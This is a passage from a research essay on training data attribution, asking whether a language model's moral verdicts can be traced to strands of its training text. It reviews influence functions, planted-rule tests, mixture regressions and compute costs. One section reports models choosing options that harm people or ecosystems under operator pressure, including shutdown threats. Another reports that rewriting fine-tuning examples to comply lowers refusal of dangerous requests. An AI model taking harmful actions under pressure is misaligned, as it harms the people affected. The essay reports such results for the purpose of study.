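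The examples that mattered also differed from model to model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on bad advice about cars, and some correlations for career and education advice were negative. When the researchers chose which examples to remove for OLMo 3, using other models' scores generally produced a smaller effect than using OLMo 3's own. Results from tracing verdicts in an open model may therefore not apply to a commercial one. Even if both models condemned the sale of the house, they might have learned to do so from different documents.

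*From Reweighting to Rewriting* gives a less encouraging result. It studied whether four models decline to answer unanswerable questions. The researchers selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence on this behaviour, then deleted them or doubled their weight. According to the formula, the two ends of the ranking should have moved the model in opposite directions. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went the wrong way.

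Rewriting the responses in the same examples had a much larger effect. Models declined more often after training on rewritten responses that declined to answer, and less often after training on ones that attempted an answer. Rewriting influential examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

The contrast was similar when the researchers traced refusals of dangerous requests in one of the models. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, its safety score was 0.841 out of 1. Deleting either the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal or those that supposedly discouraged it lowered the score to 0.825. Rewriting the first group to comply with requests lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631.

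Rewriting shows that the scores pick out places where new text has an unusually large effect on the model's behaviour. It does not show that the original text caused the original behaviour, and the inheritance conjecture is about the original text. If rewriting a set of sermons changed the verdict on the house but deleting them did not, the experiments would not have shown that the sermons were the source of the original verdict.

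Some behaviours may not come from the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a version of OLMo 3 they had fine-tuned on 25,000 examples. These included citing ethical frameworks, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored the examples with several methods, removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. For almost every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this worked little better than removing examples at random.

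Their clearest case is the phrase about feelings. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so the examples likely to have caused the phrase were easy to identify. Removing 10% of the examples did not make the phrase less common, whichever method was used to choose them. Several of the habits, including a liberal lean, also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out.

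They also tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, where the source of the harmful behaviour was obvious. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove. EK-FAC influence scores caught 71% of the bad advice, against 50% for random choice, but the rate of harmful answers after removal was only slightly lower (12% against 14%). A language model that read each example caught 97%, and removing its choices eliminated the harmful answers. Reading the examples with a language model can therefore work better than a compute-intensive influence method when the source is visible in the text. It would help less with the house, because reading would turn up condemnations of promise-breaking in every strand without showing which of them the model had learned from.

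These studies make the second step of the controlled test look essential. The bad-advice researchers knew that their fine-tuning had caused the behaviour they traced. Rosser and Lee had reason to expect that theirs had too, but it had not caused most of the habits they studied.

### Disagreement between methods and training runs

The choice of method can also change how documents rank. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, which judge a document by its gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families agreed poorly, and agreement within a family was only moderate.

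They also ran an easier test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family, and most pairs from different families stayed below 65%.

For a study of verdicts, even these figures overstate how well the methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule to each test case, and the rule could reverse the order of the scores. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore count as perfectly predictable from each other. One could score a sermon as pushing the model towards "wrong" while the other scored it as pushing towards "permissible". A researcher comparing methods should check that the methods agree on the sign of the scores as well as on which documents matter.

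Scores can also disagree when a model is retrained on the same corpus, because training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, which can produce a different model each time. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common attribution methods, including influence functions, gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should account for the randomness of training from the start. It defines a document's influence as the difference the document makes to the whole range of models that training might produce. This allows a more favourable interpretation of the poor match that Bae and colleagues found between influence scores and retraining. Removing one document shifts the range very slightly, so comparing one model with another mostly measures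 random differences between the two training runs.

Suppose the margin for the house varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing one sermon lowers the average margin by 0.001. Detecting that change would take roughly 720,000 training runs with the sermon and as many without it. If removing a few hundred documents lowered the margin by 1, a few runs would be enough. Using the same starting parameters and data order for the runs with and without the documents, as Dai and colleagues did, also reduces the noise.

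A document can also affect how much the models vary without much affecting their average. In a small regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. A sermon might likewise make the models consistently give the verdict "wrong" when their verdicts would otherwise differ from run to run. An average over runs would not show this, so a study should report both the average margin and its spread.

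### Planting an invented code of conduct

Nobody knows in advance which documents led a model to condemn the sale of the house. Researchers can test the scores by adding an invented moral rule to one strand of the training data and checking whether the scores identify the documents that contain it.

*DataDignity* (2026) describes a test that could serve as a template. The researchers further pretrained several models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They also wrote reworded versions, misleading documents on the same topics and disguised questions, so that a method could not succeed by matching rare names or copied phrases. Yu and colleagues likewise used a language model to write training documents and paraphrased rules for their tests.

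A moral version might use 20 invented rules, ten in the scripture strand and ten in the law strand. One could be that a borrower must never return a tool before sunset. The rules should be ones that ordinary morality doesn't contain, so that a model without the planted text calls the act permissible. They also need no special name, because a name would make the documents too easy to find. The test would then have five steps:

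1. Write 300 documents for each rule in the style of its strand. Some state the rule, some argue from it, and some only tell a story in which a neighbour returns a ladder at noon and people think badly of him. Several different language models should share the writing, since documents from a single model might be recognisable by their style.
2. Write decoys for each rule in both strands. These mention ladders, borrowing and sunset in similar language but pass no judgment.
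3. Train five pairs of models. Within each pair, both models have the same starting parameters, and one learns from ordinary documents of the same length and strand in place of the planted ones. The planted documents should be spread over the whole of pretraining, because documents near the end may be easier to trace.
4. Compare the verdict margins on new cases. The planted documents should push the margin well towards "wrong" in all five pairs, and leave verdicts on unrelated acts alone.
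5. Score the planted documents, the decoys and a large random sample of the corpus, then see which come out on top.

The questions should use both devotional and legal wording to address the register problem. If the sunset rule appears only in sermons and the model still answers "wrong" to a question in legal wording, the sermons should score highest for that answer too. If legal documents score highest instead, the method is matching the style of the question. If the model answers "wrong" only when the wording is devotional, the rule cannot be used for this check.

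A final variation would run the whole study on a planted contradiction. The researchers would add a rule to the scripture in the training data and its opposite to the legal texts, find wordings on which the model gives opposite verdicts, and trace the gap between those verdicts to its sources. They would know that the contradiction came from these two strands because they had planted it.

### Setting the pass mark

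The pass mark depends on what the study wants to claim, and the researchers should fix it before they trace any real verdict.

For claims about strands, a reasonable threshold is that the scores point to the correct strand for at least 18 of the 20 rules, with half of the questions written in the other strand's register. Random guessing between the two strands would reach 18 about twice in 10,000 attempts. Claims about individual documents need a further threshold, such as planted documents making up at least half of the top ten on average and clearly outnumbering decoys. With a smaller share, most of the documents a researcher reads and quotes would be the wrong ones. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, the best method met this standard comfortably for one grammatical pattern, only just for two others, and not at all for reflexive pronouns or facts.

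The scores should also pass a retraining test. For each rule, the researchers remove the 300 highest-scoring documents and train again. The margin should fall further than it does after removing 300 documents chosen by BM25, or 300 random ones of similar length from the same strand. For a given comparison, luck alone would produce this result in all five pairs of models 1 time in 32, the same level that Dai and colleagues could reach with their five models. In this test, documents that were not planted may count in the scores' favour, because ordinary text about borrowing could help a model apply the rule.

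If a method identifies the right strands but not the right documents, the study could still use it to report which strand a verdict depends on. The study should not then list influential sermons as if each one had been shown to matter.

### Why moral verdicts should be harder to trace than grammar

The planted code is easier to trace than the verdict about the house because it comes from a few hundred documents that the researchers wrote themselves. A model could have learned to condemn broken promises from almost anything in its training data.

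Grammar is easier to isolate than moral content because a small set of words or structures marks each pattern. A parser can find nearly every sentence with "himself" in it, but no filter can find every text that teaches something about promises. A novel might do so through a character's regret, without using any moral words. Isolation has already proved incomplete for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. When they removed the sentences that named both entities in a fact, only 261 of those facts disappeared. The model could apparently work out or guess the others from the remaining text.

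Common moral ideas may also be hard to trace. TrackStar retrieved fewer passages that stated a fact, or even named its entities, when the fact was among the most frequent than when it was moderately frequent. Its developers suggest that the model learned the most frequent facts early and had little left to learn from them by the end of training. The idea that people should keep their promises must be more common than nearly any fact in their test.

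Researchers also have less to check the results against than they do in linguistics. Dai and colleagues point out that linguistic theory helps to explain why a sentence without a grammatical pattern might still help a model learn it. They found that indirect evidence shared grammatical structure with its pattern much more often than random sentences did. Moral philosophy offers several theories of why promises bind, and they differ on which texts are relevant, so a researcher could defend almost any document on the list.

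Passing the planted-code test is therefore a minimum requirement. Researchers can learn more by making the test gradually harder, with 30 documents per rule instead of 300, or with only stories that never state the rule. If a method finds the sunset rule when sermons state it but misses it when the only evidence is the story of the neighbour with the ladder, its results for the house would be biased towards strands with explicit morals. Scripture might then score high only because it states a lesson that novels leave implicit.

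## Measuring the effect of a whole strand

The inheritance conjecture is about strands, but attribution methods score individual documents. If influence were strictly additive, removing a strand would change the gap between two verdicts by minus the sum of its documents' scores, divided by the number of documents in the corpus. A researcher could estimate that sum by multiplying the average score in a random sample of the strand's documents by the number of documents in the strand. In practice, the researcher has to choose between totals and averages, and the sum can badly misestimate the effect of removing a strand when another strand can take its place.

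### Totals and averages

Suppose that a corpus has the following make-up, with invented numbers.

| Text | Share of tokens | Share of influence on the gap | Influence per token, relative to the corpus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice forums | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Scripture | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| Everything else | 89.9% | 58% | 0.65 |

Forums have 20 times the total influence of scripture, but scripture has five times the influence of forums per token. A study that reported only one of these figures would mislead readers. The total estimates how much of the contradiction would disappear if the model had never seen the strand, while the per-token average estimates how much the gap would change if developers added a little more of that text. The inheritance conjecture is mainly about totals because it concerns the text the model learned from.

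The number of examples in a strand does not determine its total influence. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured the influence of different sources within two datasets. In one, automatic labelling rules that had labelled more examples had more influence. In the other, which crowdworkers had written, a worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples they had contributed.

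Shares like those in the table also make sense only if most scores have the same sign. A sermon on vows might widen the gap for the family house while a sermon on the vanity of possessions narrows it. If these effects cancelled out across the scripture strand, its net influence would be zero, and it would look irrelevant even though the model had learned a great deal from it. A study should therefore report the positive sum, the negative sum and the net figure for each strand. Large sums that cancel within one strand would fit the pluralist view that a single tradition can supply both verdicts.

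### When strands overlap

Suppose that removing either scripture or religious commentary alone from the corpus lowers the verdict margin by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1.0. Commentary quotes and paraphrases scripture, so a model trained without one can learn nearly the same thing from the other. Adding the two separate results gives 0.2, which misses four-fifths of the combined effect.

One remedy is to average each strand's effect over the possible orders of removal. If scripture is removed first, removing it causes a drop of 0.1, and then removing commentary causes a drop of 0.9. In the opposite order, the two figures swap. Each strand's average is 0.5, and the averages add up to the full drop of 1.0. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

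The Shapley value divides the effect fairly between the two strands but doesn't show that they overlap. If the model instead needed both strands, perhaps because it learns a commandment from scripture and its application to houses from commentary, removing either one would remove the full effect of 1.0, and then removing the other would change nothing. The Shapley values would still be 0.5 each. A study should therefore publish the result for every combination of strands, along with any averages. This is feasible for a coarse scheme. With scripture and commentary separated, there are five moral strands and 32 combinations to test, keeping the rest of the corpus in each.

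*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides a real example of overlap. It studied whether models can detect that researchers have artificially altered their internal activity, and scored a 32-billion-parameter model by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. The model scored −11.5 percentage points before preference training, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on 5,000 pairs from eight domains, including code, safety and mathematics, raised the score to +14.4.

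| Training pairs | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All eight domains | +14.4 |
| One domain removed | +8.3 to +14.2 |
| One domain alone | +3.8 to +14.9 |

Removing any one domain reduced the 25.9-point gain by at most 6.1 points, so no domain was necessary. Training on one domain alone produced a gain of between 15.3 and 26.4 points. Whether that makes a domain sufficient depends on the standard. The paper's main text calls every domain sufficient because each one alone pushed the score above zero, though the safety pairs alone reached only +3.8, with an uncertainty of 2.7. But the caption to the detailed results says that no single domain was necessary or sufficient, which makes sense if "sufficient" means reliably producing the whole effect.

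The ability probably came from something the domains had in common. Randomly swapping the better and worse answers lowered the score to +0.6, and training on the better answers alone left it below zero, so the comparison between answers mattered more than their subject. These results concern post-training, and the behaviour was not a moral verdict, but the same could happen with the house. If every strand teaches that promises are binding, removing any one of them might barely change the verdict of "wrong".

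### Influence functions for groups

Influence functions can estimate the effect of a group without retraining the model, but the standard estimate just adds up the scores of the group's members. Koh and colleagues tested this sum on logistic regression, for which retraining is quick. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, many of them deliberately similar. The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but usually underestimated the effects, sometimes by a lot.

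A model with one adjustable number, the margin itself, shows why. In this model, each body of text acts like a spring that pulls the margin towards some value. Scripture and commentary each pull it towards 1.125 with a stiffness of 4, and the rest of the corpus pulls it towards 0 with a stiffness of 1. The pulls balance when the margin is 1.0. Without scripture, the margin settles at 0.9, and without either religious strand it falls to 0, as in the overlap example.

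At the trained margin, each religious strand exerts a force of 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. An influence function divides this force by the total stiffness of 9, which corresponds to the Hessian. It therefore predicts that the margin will fall by 0.056 if one strand is removed and by 0.11 if both are. The second prediction is a ninth of the true effect, because the formula still uses the Hessian of the full corpus even though most of the text that made the margin hard to move has been removed.

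The Newton approximation, which Koh and colleagues use to explain their results, divides by the stiffness that remains after the removal. This gives 0.5/5 = 0.1 for one strand and 1.0/1 = 1.0 for both. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic, and it was accurate for most of their logistic regressions. However, it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group. That might be manageable for a few strands, but its success on simple models does not show that it would work for a language model.

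The sum makes the opposite error when text is added. Adding a third religious strand just like the other two would raise the margin by only 0.04, but the influence function would predict a rise of 0.06. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also warns that additive scores over-count near-duplicates.

Two other corrections add a second-order term to the formula. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, refine the estimate of how the parameters move, which improved predictions for logistic regression. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, found this correction unstable on a wider set of models. They instead correct for curvature in the quantity being traced by adding a term for each pair of examples. The term is positive when both examples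 push the model in similar directions.

Heo and colleagues retrained six small models without various groups of similar examples. Their correction predicted the results better than the plain sum in every case, raising the rank correlation by 0.67 in one. They also used it to choose 5% of a pool of fine-tuning examples for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 66.9 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random 5% and 57.3 for examples chosen by the plain sum. Many of the examples chosen by the plain sum probably taught the same thing.

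However, this correction may do little for verdicts. Heo and colleagues mostly traced losses, which curve as the model's output scores change. A verdict margin is essentially the difference between two output scores. Under the Gauss-Newton approximation, those scores are linear in the parameters, so the margin has no curvature and the extra term disappears. The extra term would also be zero in the spring example, where all the overlap comes from the change in stiffness.

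In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute a score they call Group Influence for each domain of a language model's training data. They add up the gradients of all the documents in the domain and apply the inverse Hessian once, which is an efficient way to score a strand. They present this as better than adding individual scores, but the formula is linear in the gradients, so both methods give exactly the same number. They also found that the influence of different domains changed during training, so it would be worth scoring several saved versions of the model.

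### Learning from many small models

Another approach is to train many small models on different mixtures of text, record the outcome for each, and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the mixture. Developers already do this to choose pretraining data. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) point out that the same regression is an attribution method, because its coefficients estimate how much each domain contributes to the outcome.

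They used the 200-billion-token web corpus that Wettig and colleagues had sorted by topic and format. In one version of the experiment, the domains were the 24 topics. In the other, they were 288 combinations of topic and format, such as religious news, which together covered 94% of the corpus. The main innovation is the way they choose the mixtures:

1. They cap each domain at about six times its natural share. The cap ensures that a larger model trained later on the chosen mixture will not see the same text twice.
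2. They put the domains in random order and fill each one to its cap until they have used up the token budget. Every domain is then either at its cap or absent, except for at most one that gets whatever is left.
3. They reverse the order for the next model, so that the domains left out of one mixture come first in the other.

The usual alternative, Dirichlet sampling, draws random mixtures around the natural proportions. With hundreds of domains, most of the varied mixtures break the caps, and those that remain are too alike to reveal much about any one domain. Baniecki and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of benchmark questions. On one commonsense benchmark, this varied five times less across Dirichlet mixtures than across their own mixtures.

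| | 24 domains | 288 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Small models per sampling method | 512 | 1,024 |
| Parameters per model | 30 million | 60 million |
| Training tokens per model | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Fit with capped-or-absent mixtures | Good for every type of regression | Linear regression about as good as the best alternative |
| Fit with Dirichlet mixtures | Good for every type of regression | Rank correlation of 0.39 at best |

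The results also carried over to somewhat larger models. Baniecki and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 30-million-parameter models trained on the 288 domains, then used it to predict the ranking of models with 60 million and 100 million parameters. The rank correlation was at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.42 for Dirichlet mixtures. They then used the 60-million-parameter results to choose a mixture for a model with over a billion parameters, which scored 61.5% on the commonsense benchmark, compared with 55.0% for the best competing method. That comparison used only one training run per mixture, but the method also did better on most of the other benchmarks they tried.

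The coefficients have a direct connection to document scores. Let π(*k*) be domain *k*'s share of the training text. If document effects add up, the expected outcome is

*y* = Σₖ β(*k*) π(*k*)

where β(*k*) is the average score of the documents in the domain, multiplied by the number of documents used in training. A coefficient is therefore a per-token measure, like the last column of the invented table. Multiplying it by the domain's natural share gives something closer to a total.

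### Mixtures of moral strands

To apply this design to moral verdicts, a researcher would use the strands as domains and the gap between the verdict margins as the outcome. Suppose the coefficient for religious commentary is 12 and the average for all other text is 2. Giving commentary an extra 1% of the tokens, taken from all other text, would widen the gap by 0.01 × (12 − 2) = 0.10. Only differences between coefficients matter, because under a fixed token budget, adding text from one strand means removing text from another. Fitting a separate regression for each margin would show whether commentary strengthens "wrong" under the devotional wording or "permissible" under the legal one.

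The remainder would have to be split into a couple of dozen topics. If it were left whole and made up 85% of the corpus, its cap would be the entire budget, and any mixture that reached the remainder early would contain little else. Splitting it also shows which kinds of ordinary text affect the verdict.

Rare strands need a higher cap. Under the existing cap, a strand that makes up 0.1% of the corpus could rise to only 0.6% of a small model's training text, or 6 million of its 1 billion tokens. The cap exists to protect a larger model, which a study of verdicts doesn't need to train. In a 200-billion-token corpus, the same strand would contain 200 million tokens, enough to fill a fifth of the small model's training text without repetition. At that share, the effect would be much easier to detect, but the researcher would have to assume that it shrinks in proportion when the strand returns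 to its natural share.

Overlap causes a less obvious problem. Because the caps are about six times the natural shares, each mixture draws on domains that make up only about a sixth of the corpus. When scripture is present, commentary is usually absent. In the overlap example, including scripture raises the margin by 0.9 without commentary and by 0.1 with it. If commentary is present a sixth of the time, the average effect of including scripture is

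(5/6) × 0.9 + (1/6) × 0.1 = 0.77

even though removing scripture from the full corpus would cost only 0.1. This calculation ignores the larger dose of scripture in the mixtures, but it shows that the coefficients mostly measure what a strand does when little else is available. Baniecki and colleagues make a related point in more formal terms. When effects do not add up, their coefficients resemble weighted Banzhaf values, which average a domain's effect over random selections of the others. For the model that people actually use, the question is what happens when scripture disappears and everything else stays.

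A regression can also include interactions. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe one that represents interactions among many groups of text with relatively few parameters. For the overlap example, measured from a corpus without either strand, the correct formula is

margin = 0.9*s* + 0.9*c* − 0.8*sc*

where *s* and *c* are 1 when scripture and commentary are present and 0 when they are absent. The best linear fit to the four combinations gives each strand a coefficient of 0.5. It would predict that removing one strand from the full corpus costs 0.5, five times too much.

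Heidari and colleagues tested their method on an arithmetic task that they designed to have strong interactions between its 24 groups of training data. Some groups were interchangeable, and others were useful only together. They trained a model on each of 1,024 combinations of groups, about 0.006% of those possible, then predicted the results for others. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, the error was 0.67 for a linear regression, 0.35 for one with pairwise interactions, and 0.07 for their best version. On a fine-tuning task about sport and music, the share of variation explained rose only from 58% to 67%, and on news classification, simpler methods did better overall. For five moral strands, training on all 32 combinations would be more reliable than any of these regressions.

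A model with 30 million parameters may also be too small for studying moral verdicts. It could not give a sensible answer about the house, although its margin could still be measured. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, the most influential text for smaller models mainly shared words with the answer. The small models' coefficients might therefore reflect devotional vocabulary rather than anything about promises. Baniecki and colleagues found transfer for predicting benchmark text, so a study of verdicts would need its own check, preferably on a model large enough to contradict itself reliably.

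### Removing text and adding text

Training an existing model further on a strand is much easier than pretraining a new one without it, so most experiments add text. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-Medium further on each of five religious collections separately. They then tested how well each resulting model detected hate speech against religious groups, using a standard accuracy measure called F1.

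| Further training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Pali canon | 54.4 |
| Quran | 56.9 |
| Tanakh | 59.9 |
| Bible | 62.4 |
| Vedas | 67.1 |

Every collection improved the score. But Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on secular text, so the gains could have come from further training of any kind. Detecting hate speech is also a different task from judging whether an act is wrong.

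A more recent experiment, reported in *Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026), had a better control. Northen and Wang assembled about 12 million tokens of training text around a core of 934 documents, rewritten from scientific papers, on how people, living systems and AI depend on one another. The documents describe these dependencies as facts, without prescribing values. Northen and Wang further trained five open models on this text, then gave them decisions in which an operator pressed them to choose options that harmed ecosystems or people, sometimes by threatening to shut them down.

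| Model | Harmful choices before | Harmful choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| Phi-4 | 52 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 of 300 | 0 of 297 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 109 of 300 | 85 of 300 |

The size of the effect depended on how the question was asked. When Llama had to pick from a fixed list of options, it still chose a harmful one in 64% of irreversible cases at the two highest levels of pressure. Each result comes from a single training run.

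To test whether the content mattered, Northen and Wang wrote a second corpus that matched the first in length, style and structure of reasoning but left out living systems. They tested it on another model, which had 7 billion parameters, and measured how often the model found an option that left people, nature and AI all unharmed. The rate was 55% before training, 82.5% after the welfare corpus and 42.5% after the control corpus. This is good evidence that the content made the difference, although it comes from one model and 40 scenarios. A study of moral strands would need the same kind of control, such as devotional text that never discusses promises, parents or property.

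Like the rewriting experiments, these experiments show that a body of text can produce a verdict, but not that it produced the verdict the model already had. Suppose a model learned from novels that selling the house was wrong. Further training on sermons might well strengthen that verdict, but the novels would still be its source. Similarly, Northen and Wang's corpus changed what the models did under threat, but their results do not show which pretraining text had led the models to choose harmful options in the first place.

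The concentration and timing of the documents also differ. Twelve million tokens would be about 0.0002% of a pretraining mix of 6 trillion. Concentrated at the end of training, they transformed several models' behaviour, but the same documents scattered through pretraining might have had almost no effect.

Removal tests the inheritance conjecture more directly, because it compares the original model with one trained without the strand. However, it can understate a strand's influence when strands overlap. If commentary can replace scripture, removing scripture changes little, even though the original model may have learned much from it. The researcher must also decide what should replace the removed text. Leaving a gap gives the new model less training, while filling it with legal text would add the influence of law to the result. It is usually fairest to use a proportional sample of everything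 else, excluding any other strand that the experiment is meant to remove.

A researcher could combine the two kinds of experiment for the house by pretraining four models: one on the full corpus, one without scripture or commentary, and two with only one of those strands restored. If the margin fell without both strands and recovered with either one, their effects would overlap, which removing a single strand would not show. Restoring the text from the start of training, in its natural quantity, also avoids the problem of adding it in concentrated form at the end.

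## Cost, and the models on which the work can be done

Pretraining four models to test two strands takes a lot of computation. Influence scores may save less than they seem to, because they need a gradient for every document. The computation for both can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Baniecki and colleagues report that training a model with 3.7 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens took 1,700 GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors that train these models), or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU. GPU-hours given below without a source are estimates based on this speed, and the actual figures would probably be somewhat higher.

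### Scoring a whole corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes TrackStar, which stores 65,536 numbers for each passage of its corpus. The paper reports an index of 87 terabytes, which fits four bytes per number. At two bytes per number, the index would take about 48 terabytes. Attribution for the 8-billion-parameter model was still improving as the developers added dimensions, but they stopped at 65,536 because of memory limits.

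The table extends the arithmetic to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, assuming passages of the same length. All the costs are estimates.

| | TrackStar's corpus | 6-trillion-token corpus | 0.1% sample of the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 365 million | 13.7 billion | 13.7 million |
| Computing every gradient once | 7,100 GPU-hours | 230,000 GPU-hours | 230 GPU-hours |
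| Index at two bytes per number | 48 terabytes | 1.8 petabytes | 1.8 terabytes |
| Index at four bytes per number | 96 terabytes | 3.6 petabytes | 3.6 terabytes |

Scoring all 6 trillion tokens requires computing every gradient once, which would take about as much computation as pretraining the model again. Retraining without some of the text gives a more direct answer, but only about the text left out, whereas a single pass over the gradients covers every document and strand.

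Storing the gradients is easier to avoid, because researchers who fix their wordings in advance can keep just the scores. The scores of 13.7 billion passages for 100 wordings would take up only about 5.5 terabytes.

### What a sample can miss

A university group could afford to score a random 0.1% of the corpus. The sample would still contain plenty of text from any common strand. If 5% of passages were religious, for example, it would include about 685,000 religious passages.

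Sampling is less reliable for a rare strand. Suppose academic philosophy supplies 2 million of the 13.7 billion passages, and nearly all its influence on the gap between the verdicts comes from 200 of them. The sample would contain about 2,000 philosophy passages, but 82% of the time it would include none of those 200, and philosophy would look irrelevant. If it included one, multiplying by 1,000 to estimate the total would make philosophy look five times as influential as it is.

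Sampling rare kinds of text at a higher rate largely solves this problem. Scoring a tenth of the philosophy passages would take three or four GPU-hours and find about 20 of the 200 important ones. But the researcher must first know which passages are philosophy. Running a 140-million-parameter classifier over the whole corpus would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, several times as many as scoring the sample. Using a corpus that already has topic labels, or a separate collection of philosophy papers known to be in the training data, would avoid most of that computation.

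### Training many small models

The regression approach, which trains small models on different mixtures of text, is far cheaper. Training 512 models with 30 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/2,000 of the number needed for a full gradient pass over 6 trillion tokens. Baniecki and colleagues report 0.2 GPU-hours per model, or about 100 GPU-hours for all 512. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $300, compared with about $700,000 for the full pass.

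Models this small cannot give reliable moral verdicts. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that accuracy close to chance limits what attribution can show. The measured outcome would therefore have to be the probability that a model assigns to verdict text, such as "he was wrong to sell the house" compared with "he was free to sell the house". This probability varies smoothly even when a model can't give a sensible answer. Small models may respond mainly to vocabulary, so the crossed wordings are especially important.

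There is some evidence that results from small models carry over to abilities those models lack. For code and mathematics, Baniecki and colleagues increased their small models to 100 million parameters, then used them to choose training mixtures for models with 3.7 billion. The larger model trained on their code mixture solved 44.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 30.4% for the best alternative. Matlin and colleagues describe a project that used a 160-million-parameter model to find tokens that contributed to toxic output. Suppressing those tokens during training made models with up to a billion parameters much less toxic.

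Neither result concerns moral verdicts, and choosing a good mixture is easier than measuring each strand's contribution accurately. A direct check would be to train larger models on the two mixtures that should give the widest and narrowest gaps. Each of Baniecki and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models took 233 GPU-hours to train, so three runs on each mixture would take about 1,400. A model of that size may not contradict itself reliably enough for the check to work.

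### STRIDE and the linear datamodeling score

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing a gradient of the full model for every document. It freezes the trained model and fits small add-ons to it, each of which shifts the model's predictions as training on one subset of the corpus might. For a new question, STRIDE measures how much each add-on changes the probability of the answer, then uses the list of documents in each subset to search for a small set of documents that would explain those changes.

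The main test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on random subsets of the corpus and record how well each one predicts a given text. They also add up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset to predict how the models will rank. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. It is 1 if the predicted ranking is perfect and about 0 if it is unrelated to the actual one.

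Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets and 500 test texts. The running times are for their largest model, and those for LoGRA and AirRep are extrapolated because neither method could finish at that size.

| Method | Score, 897 million parameters | Score, 1.38 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| Similar meaning (GTE text embeddings) | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
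| Compressed gradients (LoGRA) | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 |
| Encoder trained on the results of many small training runs (AirRep) | 0.144 | – | 116 |
| STRIDE | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE is the most accurate method and one of the fastest, but all the methods score low. Another statistic in the paper implies that STRIDE puts two subsets in the right order about 56% of the time. Random differences between training runs would lower the score of even a perfect method, so some of the shortfall is not due to the methods. It is more worrying that GTE, which compares texts without using the traced model, beat the gradient method on the largest model.

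STRIDE did poorly on a different test, in which one training step on its top-ranked documents changed the probability of the test text by almost exactly as much as a step on random documents. The reference models were also probably not fully trained. Fully training 256 of them at the largest size, each on 30% of the text, would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, which is more than a year on the single GPU that Dagli and colleagues describe.

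STRIDE also assumes that few documents influence any given answer. For a typical question, it assigned influence to only about 55 of millions of documents. If a verdict on the house depended slightly on a hundred thousand sermons, STRIDE would still return a short list, and the sum of its scores would be a poor measure of the strand's influence. The linear datamodeling score might not reveal this problem, because large random subsets all contain nearly the same proportion of scripture. A study of strands would need a version of the test with subsets that contain different amounts of each strand.

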